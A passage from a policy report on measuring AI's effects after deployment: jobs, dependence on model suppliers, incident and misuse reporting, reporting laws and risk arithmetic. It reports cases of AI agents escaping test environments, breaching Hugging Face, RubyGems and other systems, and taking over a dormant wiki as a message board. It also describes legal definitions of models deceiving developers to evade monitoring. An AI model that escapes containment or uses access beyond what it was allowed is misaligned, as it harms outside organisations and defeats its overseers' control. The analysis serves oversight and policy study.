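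This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI simply replaces workers, but it has two limitations. The records end in December 2024, before most of today's AI agents existed. Comparisons between firms can also mislead, because one firm's use of AI can affect other firms. If an accounting firm adopts AI and wins clients from a rival that has not, and the rival stops hiring trainees as a result, comparing the two would suggest that AI protects jobs.

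French data points in a similar direction. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France analysis, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. They also report that fewer contracts ended, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

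Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of occupations in the United States had barely changed 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the payroll study, which found no general loss of jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

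*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, seems to contradict Fairlie and Wu. It found that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. The findings can both be true, because Fairlie and Wu mainly studied graduates of all subjects together, which dilutes an effect on a few subjects, and because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. The Census paper attributes part of the loss in earnings to such moves into lower-paying sectors.

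Meng and Chen calculated which effects on employment two null results from American survey data rule out. By mid-2026, workers were spending at most about 6% of their hours with generative AI and reported saving about 2% of their hours. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into lower employment, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In one comparison, that extreme case corresponds to a response of 0.36 for each unit of time spent with AI. The data could rule out only responses above 0.39, so they could not exclude even this case. The calculation rests on many assumptions, including that all occupations respond alike, but it is a good reason not to conclude from a null result that AI has had no effect.

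The studies make it likely that young people in several countries are finding it harder to enter office jobs exposed to AI. It is unclear how much of this AI has caused, and the Danish result makes it doubtful that firms that adopted AI were directly replacing beginners with it in the first two years.

### From fewer beginners to more dependence

Anthropic may be an early example of a firm that would struggle without AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that junior roles now make up a smaller share of the company's technical vacancies. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

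A fast-growing AI developer is not a typical employer, but this case shows how jobs and dependence on models are connected. A firm that hires fewer beginners has fewer people who could take over when the model is unavailable, and in a few years it will have fewer experienced people who learned to do the work without it.

### How widely do businesses use AI, and whose?

Surveys of adoption can exaggerate dependence because they count people who have used a chatbot but don't need one. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in Denmark. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, but only 28% did so daily. Where employers did none of these things, the figures were 40% and 7%. Hours of use are a better guide to dependence than the number of users. In the American figures Meng and Chen cite, use rose from about 4%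 of work hours in late 2024 to about 6% in mid-2026.

Finding out whose models fill those hours is much harder. An estimate of market share can count customers, requests or money, and the leader may depend on which is counted. Suppose one developer has 900 small business customers that each send 100 requests a day, and another has 100 large ones that each send 9,000. The first has 90% of the customers, but the second has 91% of the requests. If the second also charges half as much per request, its share of spending is 83%.

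Routing services such as OpenRouter give customers access to many developers' models through one connection, so they can count traffic across competing companies. But their customers can already switch models easily. A hospital with a single supplier and no alternative has no reason to use a routing service, so it is unlikely to appear in their figures. Developers' own figures also have gaps. The API data in the Economic Index covers only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out businesses that use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon.

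Financial supervisors have gone furthest in collecting this kind of information. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use the registers to identify critical suppliers, based on how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon has its contract with Amazon, so a list of direct suppliers can include Amazon but leave out Anthropic, which develops Claude.

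Supervisors elsewhere know less. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named reliance on a few suppliers as one of the main dangers of AI in finance. A year later it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data.

### What outages and withdrawals have shown

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted many websites and apps, including those of several British banks. The AI search company Perplexity also went down, and its chief executive blamed Amazon. Perplexity offered its users models from several developers, which would have helped if one of the models had failed but didn't protect against a failure of the cloud service Perplexity ran on.

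Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 for legal, not technical, reasons. The withdrawal is weak evidence about dependence. Fable had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have built anything important on it, and the government's order did not cover Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model that had run hospital appointment systems for two years would be a much harder test.

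When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a more capable model in August 2025, so many people objected that the company gave paying users access to the old model again within days. For the people who objected, the new model was not an adequate substitute. A software company can have the same problem for more practical reasons, since instructions it has refined for one model may work badly with another.

### Why market share understates dependence

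Suppose four companies sell assistants to all the pharmacies in a region.

| Seller | Share of pharmacies | Model | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 40% | Model A | Cloud X |
| Seller 2 | 30% | Model A | Cloud Y |
| Seller 3 | 20% | Model B | Cloud Y |
| Seller 4 | 10% | Model C | Cloud Y |

If Model A fails, 70% of pharmacies lose their assistant, and if Cloud Y fails, 60% do. A regulator who looked only at the sellers would conclude that the worst single failure could affect 40%. Sellers 2 and 3 compete with each other and use models from different developers, but both depend on Cloud Y. A pharmacy that bought from both would be protected against a fault in either model but not in the cloud.

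Even the share of each model and cloud doesn't show how much harm a failure would do, because some customers can switch. Let sᵢ be seller i's share of pharmacies, and fᵢ(t) the fraction of its normal service that it can restore by other means within t hours. After a failure, the loss of service at that time is

Σ sᵢ [1 − fᵢ(t)],

added up over the sellers that the failure hits. If Model A fails and Seller 2 can move all its customers to Model B within an hour, the loss falls from 70% to 40%.

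That assumes Model B can handle the extra load. It normally serves 20% of pharmacies and would have to serve 50%, two and a half times as many. If Seller 1 also switched to it, it would have to serve 90%, four and a half times its usual load. Each seller might have tested its fallback successfully and still find it overloaded when everyone needed it at once.

To measure how replaceable a model is, an assessor would need:

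- the model, version, host and cloud region behind each application, including any that a supplier's own suppliers use;
- the tasks that stop without it, and how long the business can safely wait;
- the planned fallback, and whether it shares a developer, host or region with the original;
- the time a switch takes in practice, including contracts, security checks and staff training;
- the quality of the fallback on the business's own tasks, with its existing instructions;
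- the number of staff who can still do the work unaided;
- the spare capacity of other suppliers if many customers switch in the same hour;
- records of past outages, with the number of customers affected and the share that switched successfully.

Businesses could supply the first three items from their contracts and plans. Most of the others require a drill in which a business turns the model off for an afternoon and records what happens. To measure spare capacity, several businesses would have to switch at the same time, because a business that switches alone will usually find plenty.

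## What do incident and misuse reports add?

Usage data and payroll records show what is common. Reports of single cases can reveal harms that nobody thought to count, but they are a poor guide to how often those harms occur.

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and she ends up in hospital with kidney damage. This is an incident, because an AI system contributed to harm. If the pharmacist hears what she is planning and stops her, it is a near miss. A misuse report describes people who deliberately use a model to do harm or break its rules, such as a gang that has the model write thousands of fake prescriptions. Often only the developer can write such a report, because the gang won't report itself and its victims may not know that anyone used AI.

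### How public databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue launched in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, mostly in the form of news articles. Editors check each submission and group reports of the same event under one incident number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. It searches the news for events involving AI, then uses a language model to summarise each one and explain why it counts as an incident (it caused harm) or a hazard (it could have caused harm).

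The monitor can have several entries about one event, so adding up its entries can overcount events. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The entry for 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) reported breaches of four more platforms. In August, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) covered the two-week halt in development and testing that followed.

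Each entry contains new facts, which helps anyone following the case, but a researcher counting entries would count one chain of events as three. Human editors can merge duplicates, though they still have to decide whether a break-in at five platforms is one incident or five.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported.

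The table shows an invented example in which all three change.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 2.5 billion | × 2.5 |
| Harms per million conversations | 4 | 2 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 4,000 | 5,000 | × 1.25 |
| Share of harms reported | 1% | 1.6% | × 1.6 |
| Reports | 40 | 80 | × 2 |

Reports double and total harm rises by a quarter, even though the risk in each conversation halves. Someone deciding whether to ask the assistant a question needs to know the risk per conversation, while a health service planning for extra patients needs to know the total harm.

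An incident database contains only the harms that were reported. Developers could supply figures on how much their models are used, though most publish little about this. Nobody knows what share of harms is reported. To estimate it, researchers would have to find harms in some other way, for instance in hospital records, and check how many of them also appear in the database.

The share of incidents that become public can change quickly for reasons unrelated to danger. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. More cases became public partly because the company had changed its policy. Journalists also look harder for similar stories after a dramatic incident, and lose interest once such stories become routine.

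Reports can also arrive months late. Euractiv reports that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, but that the incident became public only in September, when independent researchers revealed it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two more examples. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A chart of incidents by publication date would therefore show some spring incidents in the autumn.

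Drug regulators have the same trouble with reports of side effects, because they often don't know how many people took a drug. One of their methods compares reports with other reports. For AI models, it would be

share of model A's reports that concern medicines ÷ share of other models' reports that concern medicines.

If 10 of 200 reports about model A concern medicines, compared with 20 of 2,000 reports about other models, the ratio of the two shares is 5% ÷ 1%, or 5. If more news coverage doubled all four numbers, the ratio would stay the same. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure risk. If many pharmacies used model A, its ratio would be high even if its advice were excellent.

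One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and it may show which safeguard failed and what the developer should test next.

### Misuse that shows up only across accounts

Some misuse looks innocent when each conversation is read on its own. Tamkin and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic found with Clio, its tool for grouping similar conversations. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but authorised staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them.

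Comparison with ordinary conversations helps show whether a count is too high to be chance. Suppose 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations asks for keywords about garden sheds. In a million conversations, an analyst would expect about ten such requests and would almost never see more than 25 by chance. If 150 accounts make 400 of these requests, they probably have something in common, though it may be harmless, such as an exercise set by a marketing course. The count doesn't show motive, and Anthropic does not ban accounts based on Clio's clusters alone.

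Clio also revealed a group of accounts that used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and accounts whose owners resold access to Claude without permission. Several schemes used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

Even so, Anthropic can compare only its own accounts, so it sees just part of a network spread across several developers. Attackers can also divide a harmful project into tasks that look harmless. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* notes that a state-linked group did this with Claude in a large cyberattack that Anthropic reported. Claude carried out the tasks without the full context of the attackers' intentions.

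The totals in misuse reports also depend on how well a company detects misuse. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's automatic safety classifiers with a second model's ratings of the same conversations. The average scores for each cluster broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but there were large gaps. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. They often missed translations of explicit material, and wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. If improved classifiers caught twice as many violations, Anthropic's misuse figures would double even if users' behaviour stayed the same.

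### Did AI cause the rise in cyberattacks in late 2026?

Victims' reports of cyberattacks are a partial check on developers' figures, because a victim can notice an attack whichever model the attacker used. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, a trade that Clio had also detected. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

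According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At the spring rate, it would have received at most about 107 in 16 days, so more than 700 of the reports need another explanation.

AI is a plausible cause of the rise in reported breaches, and Nippon.com says it is suspected in many of them, but there could be other causes. When attackers break into a software supplier, every customer whose data they reach may file its own report, so one attack can produce dozens of reports. Hackers may also have found a flaw in a popular program. Businesses that have read about AI attacks for months may be checking their systems more carefully and reporting more of what they find.

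The British statement is better evidence about AI because it describes how the attackers worked, while the Japanese figures give only the number of breaches organisations reported. Together they make it likely that AI contributed to a real increase. Neither shows how much of the increase would have happened without AI, since some attackers who used it could have succeeded with older tools.

Developers could narrow the uncertainty by matching victims' records to the accounts that sent the attackers' requests, but not when the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

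### Who has to report, and how quickly?

Mandatory reporting could bring a larger share of harms to light and make their discovery less dependent on news coverage. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

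Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act creates the duty to report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the article, and DLA Piper (2025) gives the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta compare reporting deadlines across the American states, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's revenue threshold.

| | EU | California | New York |
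|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue over $500 million |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Three kinds of event that involve actual harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The same definition as California |
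| How fast | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent cases a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition as the other two states.

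The EU's Code of Practice defines "without undue delay" as a fixed number of days for the developers who sign it. After learning that their model was involved, they have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The Code also covers near misses. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code mentions them three times, while the Act never does. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to update their report on a model or reassess their safety framework after one. But they don't have to report each one to the AI Office.

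Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) states that one purpose of this duty is to warn authorities early about harmful patterns. A definition that requires serious harm serves that purpose poorly, because the warning comes only after the harm has happened.

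### Did American law cover the Hugging Face incident?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own models, which had escaped during a test of their hacking ability.

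California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how a break-in at an outside company could fall below that threshold. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

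The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to get round its controls or monitoring.
- This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.
- It must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so the condition about deception was hard to judge. The condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. They thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be hardest to satisfy.

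All three conditions must hold. If a company's lawyers thought each had an independent 60% chance of being met, they would put the chance of all three at 0.6³, or about 22%. The company may also need a full investigation to find out whether the conditions hold, although reports are supposed to help the authorities decide what to investigate. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

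Few people defended the threshold afterwards. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but too late for them to serve as an early warning.

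### Did EU law require a report?

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, which judged the information insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Reporting was required only if the Act applied to models in an internal test and the break-in counted as a serious incident.

The case against applying the reporting rules to the breach starts with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside them, because the test was internal, the model was unreleased and Article 55 applies to developers of models on the market. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it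 never released. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test.

On the other side, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. The exemption also excludes real-world testing, and the agents acted on real systems. The European Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews interview in which an unnamed Commission official took a narrower position, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.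 That condition may apply here because Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

Even if these arguments about the Act's reach succeed, the event must also meet the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably doesn't, because nobody died or was injured, critical infrastructure kept running, and no one has shown a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

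The argument that the Act applied to this case is fairly strong, mainly because of GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument that the harm was serious enough to require a report is weaker on the Act's wording alone. It is much stronger with the Code, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI signed it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that future ones may not have to be reported. Because OpenAI filed a report, no court has had to decide whether it was required to.

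### What could still go unreported

A small change to the facts could remove the duty to report. If the unreleased model alone had escaped, the argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol would not apply. If the agents had escaped but been stopped before they reached another company's systems, the incident would have been a near miss, and neither the Act nor the American state laws require developers to report near misses as such.

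Two other OpenAI cases from 2026 show how unclear the boundary is. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing to report, but the authorities would need details to judge that for themselves.

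In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Nobody has shown any measurable harm. TNW and Hennis both wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI, while Euractiv wrote ten days later that the company had not reported the case. The first account is more likely to be correct, because Hennis names the spokesperson and quotes his comments on the filing. Still, the disagreement shows that outsiders can learn too little about official incident reports to get even a simple count from them.

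Authorities may also miss an incident because nobody knows which model was involved. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind a break-in to its systems, and the public learned which model it was only because OpenAI came forward. If the model had been open-weight, there might have been no developer to come forward. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents and rules on which records developers must keep. It also recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

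With a lower reporting threshold, regulators could receive so many minor reports that they overlook a serious one. A company that searches hard for near misses would also report more of them than a careless rival, and so look more dangerous. GovAI therefore proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, in which companies could combine and anonymise cases. These reports could also include the number of tests or hours of agent use, which regulators need to calculate incident rates and which public databases lack.

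Customer data, even every ChatGPT conversation, would not have revealed the Hugging Face incident, because it happened during a test that involved no customers. For that test, OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that block risky hacking requests in its public products, so a count of blocked requests would not have included the agents' actions. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Assessors who want early warning of a loss of control therefore also need records of developers' tests and internal use.

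Regulators do not yet receive such records routinely. In late November, four months after the break-in, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

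## How do companies and regulators turn the data into a risk assessment?

Product-safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. A developer may know exactly how many incidents its model has caused and still be unable to estimate how much harm to expect next year. To estimate both probability and severity, an assessor has to combine several kinds of post-deployment data, and the result can be badly wrong even when each figure is accurate.

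### From counts to an estimate

The simplest estimate multiplies four figures:

expected harm = exposure × prevalence × probability of harm × severity.

The table applies this to dangerous advice about medicines, with invented numbers.

| Step | What the assessor needs to know | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Conversations about medicines each month, across all products | 100 million |
| Prevalence | Share in which the model gives dangerous advice | 1 in 100,000 |
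| Probability of harm | Share of those cases in which someone ends up in hospital | 1 in 50 |
| Severity | Average stay | 5 days |

The model gives 1,000 dangerous answers a month, which put 20 people in hospital for a total of 100 days. The number of days in hospital is usually the hardest figure to find, because the companies that store the conversations don't see who falls ill.

When an assessor multiplies rates to estimate injuries, each rate must be measured among the cases left from the previous step. Suppose 90% of the people who ask have healthy kidneys. The model gives them bad advice 1 time in 1,000, and bad advice harms 1 in 1,000 of those who get it. The other 10% have kidney disease. They get bad advice 1 time in 100, and it harms 1 in 10 of those who get it. Across both groups, the error rate is 0.19%, and bad advice would harm 1.09% of people if everyone got it. Multiplying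 these two averages gives about 21 injuries per million conversations, but the true figure is about 101, because people with kidney disease are more likely both to get bad advice and to be harmed by it. An assessor can avoid this error by measuring harm only among people who got bad advice.

Correlated failures cause another error, because the harm from one failure can depend on how many others happen at the same time. For example, ten hospitals might have appointment systems that each fail on 1% of days. When one fails, neighbouring hospitals take its urgent patients, so the harm is small, say 1 unit. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, ten failures on the same day do 100 units of harm. Multiplying the number of hospitals by the failure rate and the harm from a single failure gives 10 × 0.01 × 1, or 0.1 units a day. This is close to the true average of 0.109 if the systems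 fail independently. But if they all run on one model and always fail together, they do 100 units of harm on one day in 100, so the true average is 1 unit a day, ten times the estimate.

For N systems that each fail with probability p, with correlation r between them, the average harm under this rule is

N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r] + (Np)²,

which is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean. Even at r = 0.1 the result is 0.198, almost twice the figure for independent failures. An assessor can't work this out from each hospital's failure rate. It takes records that show which systems failed on the same day.

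The estimate also needs a range. If prevalence, probability of harm and severity could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about seven, so the estimate of 100 hospital days a month would have a range of 15 to 670. If the errors have a common cause, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. A wide range may still be enough to make a decision. If a fix is worth making to prevent 15 hospital days a month, the developer doesn't need a better estimate.

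When an assessor has no figure for one of the steps, leaving the risk out of the assessment amounts to assuming that it is zero. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to keep tracking important risks that they can't yet measure.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Prevalence figures usually come from a classifier, a program that sorts conversations. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a classifier finds 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (its false-positive rate).

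| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so a company that published the number of flags would overstate the problem almost elevenfold. The flagged share is made up of correct and false alarms:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

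Solving for prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here that is (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0001, which matches the true rate of 100 in a million. But the correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the company estimated this rate at 0.05% instead of 0.1%, it would calculate 656 harmful conversations in a million, more than six times the true number. If it estimated 0.11%, it would get a negative number.

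A more reliable method is to have people read some of the flagged conversations. In a random sample of 200, they would find about 17 harmful ones. If the sensitivity really is 90%, the true number is roughly 50 to 150 in a million, allowing for chance. Sensitivity is harder to check because the ten missed conversations are among almost a million unflagged ones, and reading 10,000 of them would probably turn up none. Developers therefore test a classifier on conversations they already know to be harmful, but these may be easier to recognise than the ones it misses in practice.

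Changes over time are easier to measure than levels. If flags rose from 1,090 to 1,180 per million while the classifier and the mix of conversations stayed the same, the extra 90 flags would mean about 100 more harmful conversations per million. That would be double the earlier number, although flags rose by only 8%. The false-positive rate hardly affects this calculation because it is the same in both months. If the company improved its classifier in between, the two counts would not be comparable unless it ran both versions on the same conversations.

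OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of distress but not its detector's error rates, so outsiders could not make any of these corrections.

### Did the model cause the harm?

Even a perfect count of injured users doesn't show how many would have been injured anyway. Stein and colleagues argue that governments could infer causes by linking data on integration, usage and incidents with other statistics, for example by comparing regions.

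Suppose pharmacies in the north of a country adopt the same AI assistant in March and pharmacies in the south do not. Over the next six months, hospital admissions for kidney damage rise from 20 to 26 per 100,000 people in the north, and from 18 to 21 in the south. The estimated effect is

(26 − 20) − (21 − 18) = 3 admissions per 100,000 people.

Subtracting the change in the south removes the effect of anything that influenced both regions, such as a hot summer. The method assumes that without the assistant, admissions in the north would have risen by the same amount as in the south. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether admissions in the two regions rose and fell together in earlier years.

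Researchers can then use usage data to check whether the result is believable. If only 100 people per 100,000 asked the assistant about painkillers, and it gave bad advice 1 time in 1,000, there would be about 0.1 bad answers per 100,000 people. That is too few to have caused three admissions, so the researchers would have to look for another explanation. They would need both the hospital records and the chat logs to discover this.

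Correcting the model provides another test, because admissions should fall afterward if the model was raising them. But if the developer updates the model everywhere on the same day, there is no region left to compare against. The developer could release harmless changes one region at a time to learn from them, but it should not delay fixing a dangerous fault.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for drugs. According to Stein and colleagues, it monitors the effects of drugs on whole populations and links them to what individual doctors observe. It can then add a warning to the label or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market. Evidence from other fields is also encouraging. Reporting systems in healthcare work best when a report leads to a standard corrective action, and accident investigation has cut transport deaths sharply, but only in high-income countries.

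The comparison with drugs has limits. Prescription records list the patient, drug, dose and date, but nothing in a hospital record shows that a patient asked a chatbot for advice. A developer may also change a model several times in a few months, whereas a drug's formula stays the same for years, and each software company gives the model different instructions. Some harms are harder to track too, because nobody records lost skills or a gradual loss of trust the way hospitals code kidney damage. Researchers could close some of these gaps by matching individual chats to medical records, but few patients would accept the loss of privacy. Regional totals avoid that problem but can reveal only fairly large effects.

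### How the Code of Practice uses the data

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must do a full risk assessment before releasing a model and lighter checks throughout its life, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which reproduces the text.

The developer first identifies the risks, which always include the Code's four fixed risks. It searches for others using what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including incidents, near misses and the results of monitoring after release. A developer's first model has no record of its own, so this information has to come from earlier models or competitors' models. The number of users is one possible source of risk, and under the Code, this number includes people who use the model through other companies' products. The pharmacy's customers would therefore count here, although they may not be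 among the registered users the Commission considers when it classifies a model.

For each risk, the developer gathers background information, tests the model, describes how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. It may express the estimate in numbers or as a single word such as "moderate". Two developers could both report a moderate risk but mean very different amounts of harm.

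Developers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria they write and justify themselves, with a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. For the four fixed risks, the criteria are tiers based on the model's capabilities. Developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk, but don't have to, so they could write tiers under which no amount of usage would change the decision. That makes sense for a model that can help design a pathogen, because one user is enough to cause the harm. But it is a weakness for harmful manipulation, since the effect on an election depends on how many voters the model reaches.

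If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must either reduce it and assess it again before going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model. For instance, it can filter requests or release the model in stages, using monitoring results to decide when to widen access.

After release, developers must carry out "appropriate" monitoring. The Code suggests methods such as collecting users' feedback, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums and known malware, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers must monitor the model inside their own products, but the Code does not require them to monitor products that other companies build on it. They must also document how the model is integrated into AI systems, but only as far as they know. The Code therefore does least to produce integration data, the main evidence an assessor needs to judge dependence on one supplier.

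Monitoring can restart the whole procedure. A developer must update its report to the AI Office when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible reasons include a change in how people use the model, its use in new kinds of product, and a serious incident or near miss. The developer must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little about the model has changed.

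The risk assessment depends partly on who inside the company reads the data. OpenAI, for example, released its sycophantic update in 2025 despite some expert testers' doubts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing assurance that the process works. A developer can satisfy the Code by giving the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or products and so has less reason to favour a popular release.

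### What the AI Office can demand

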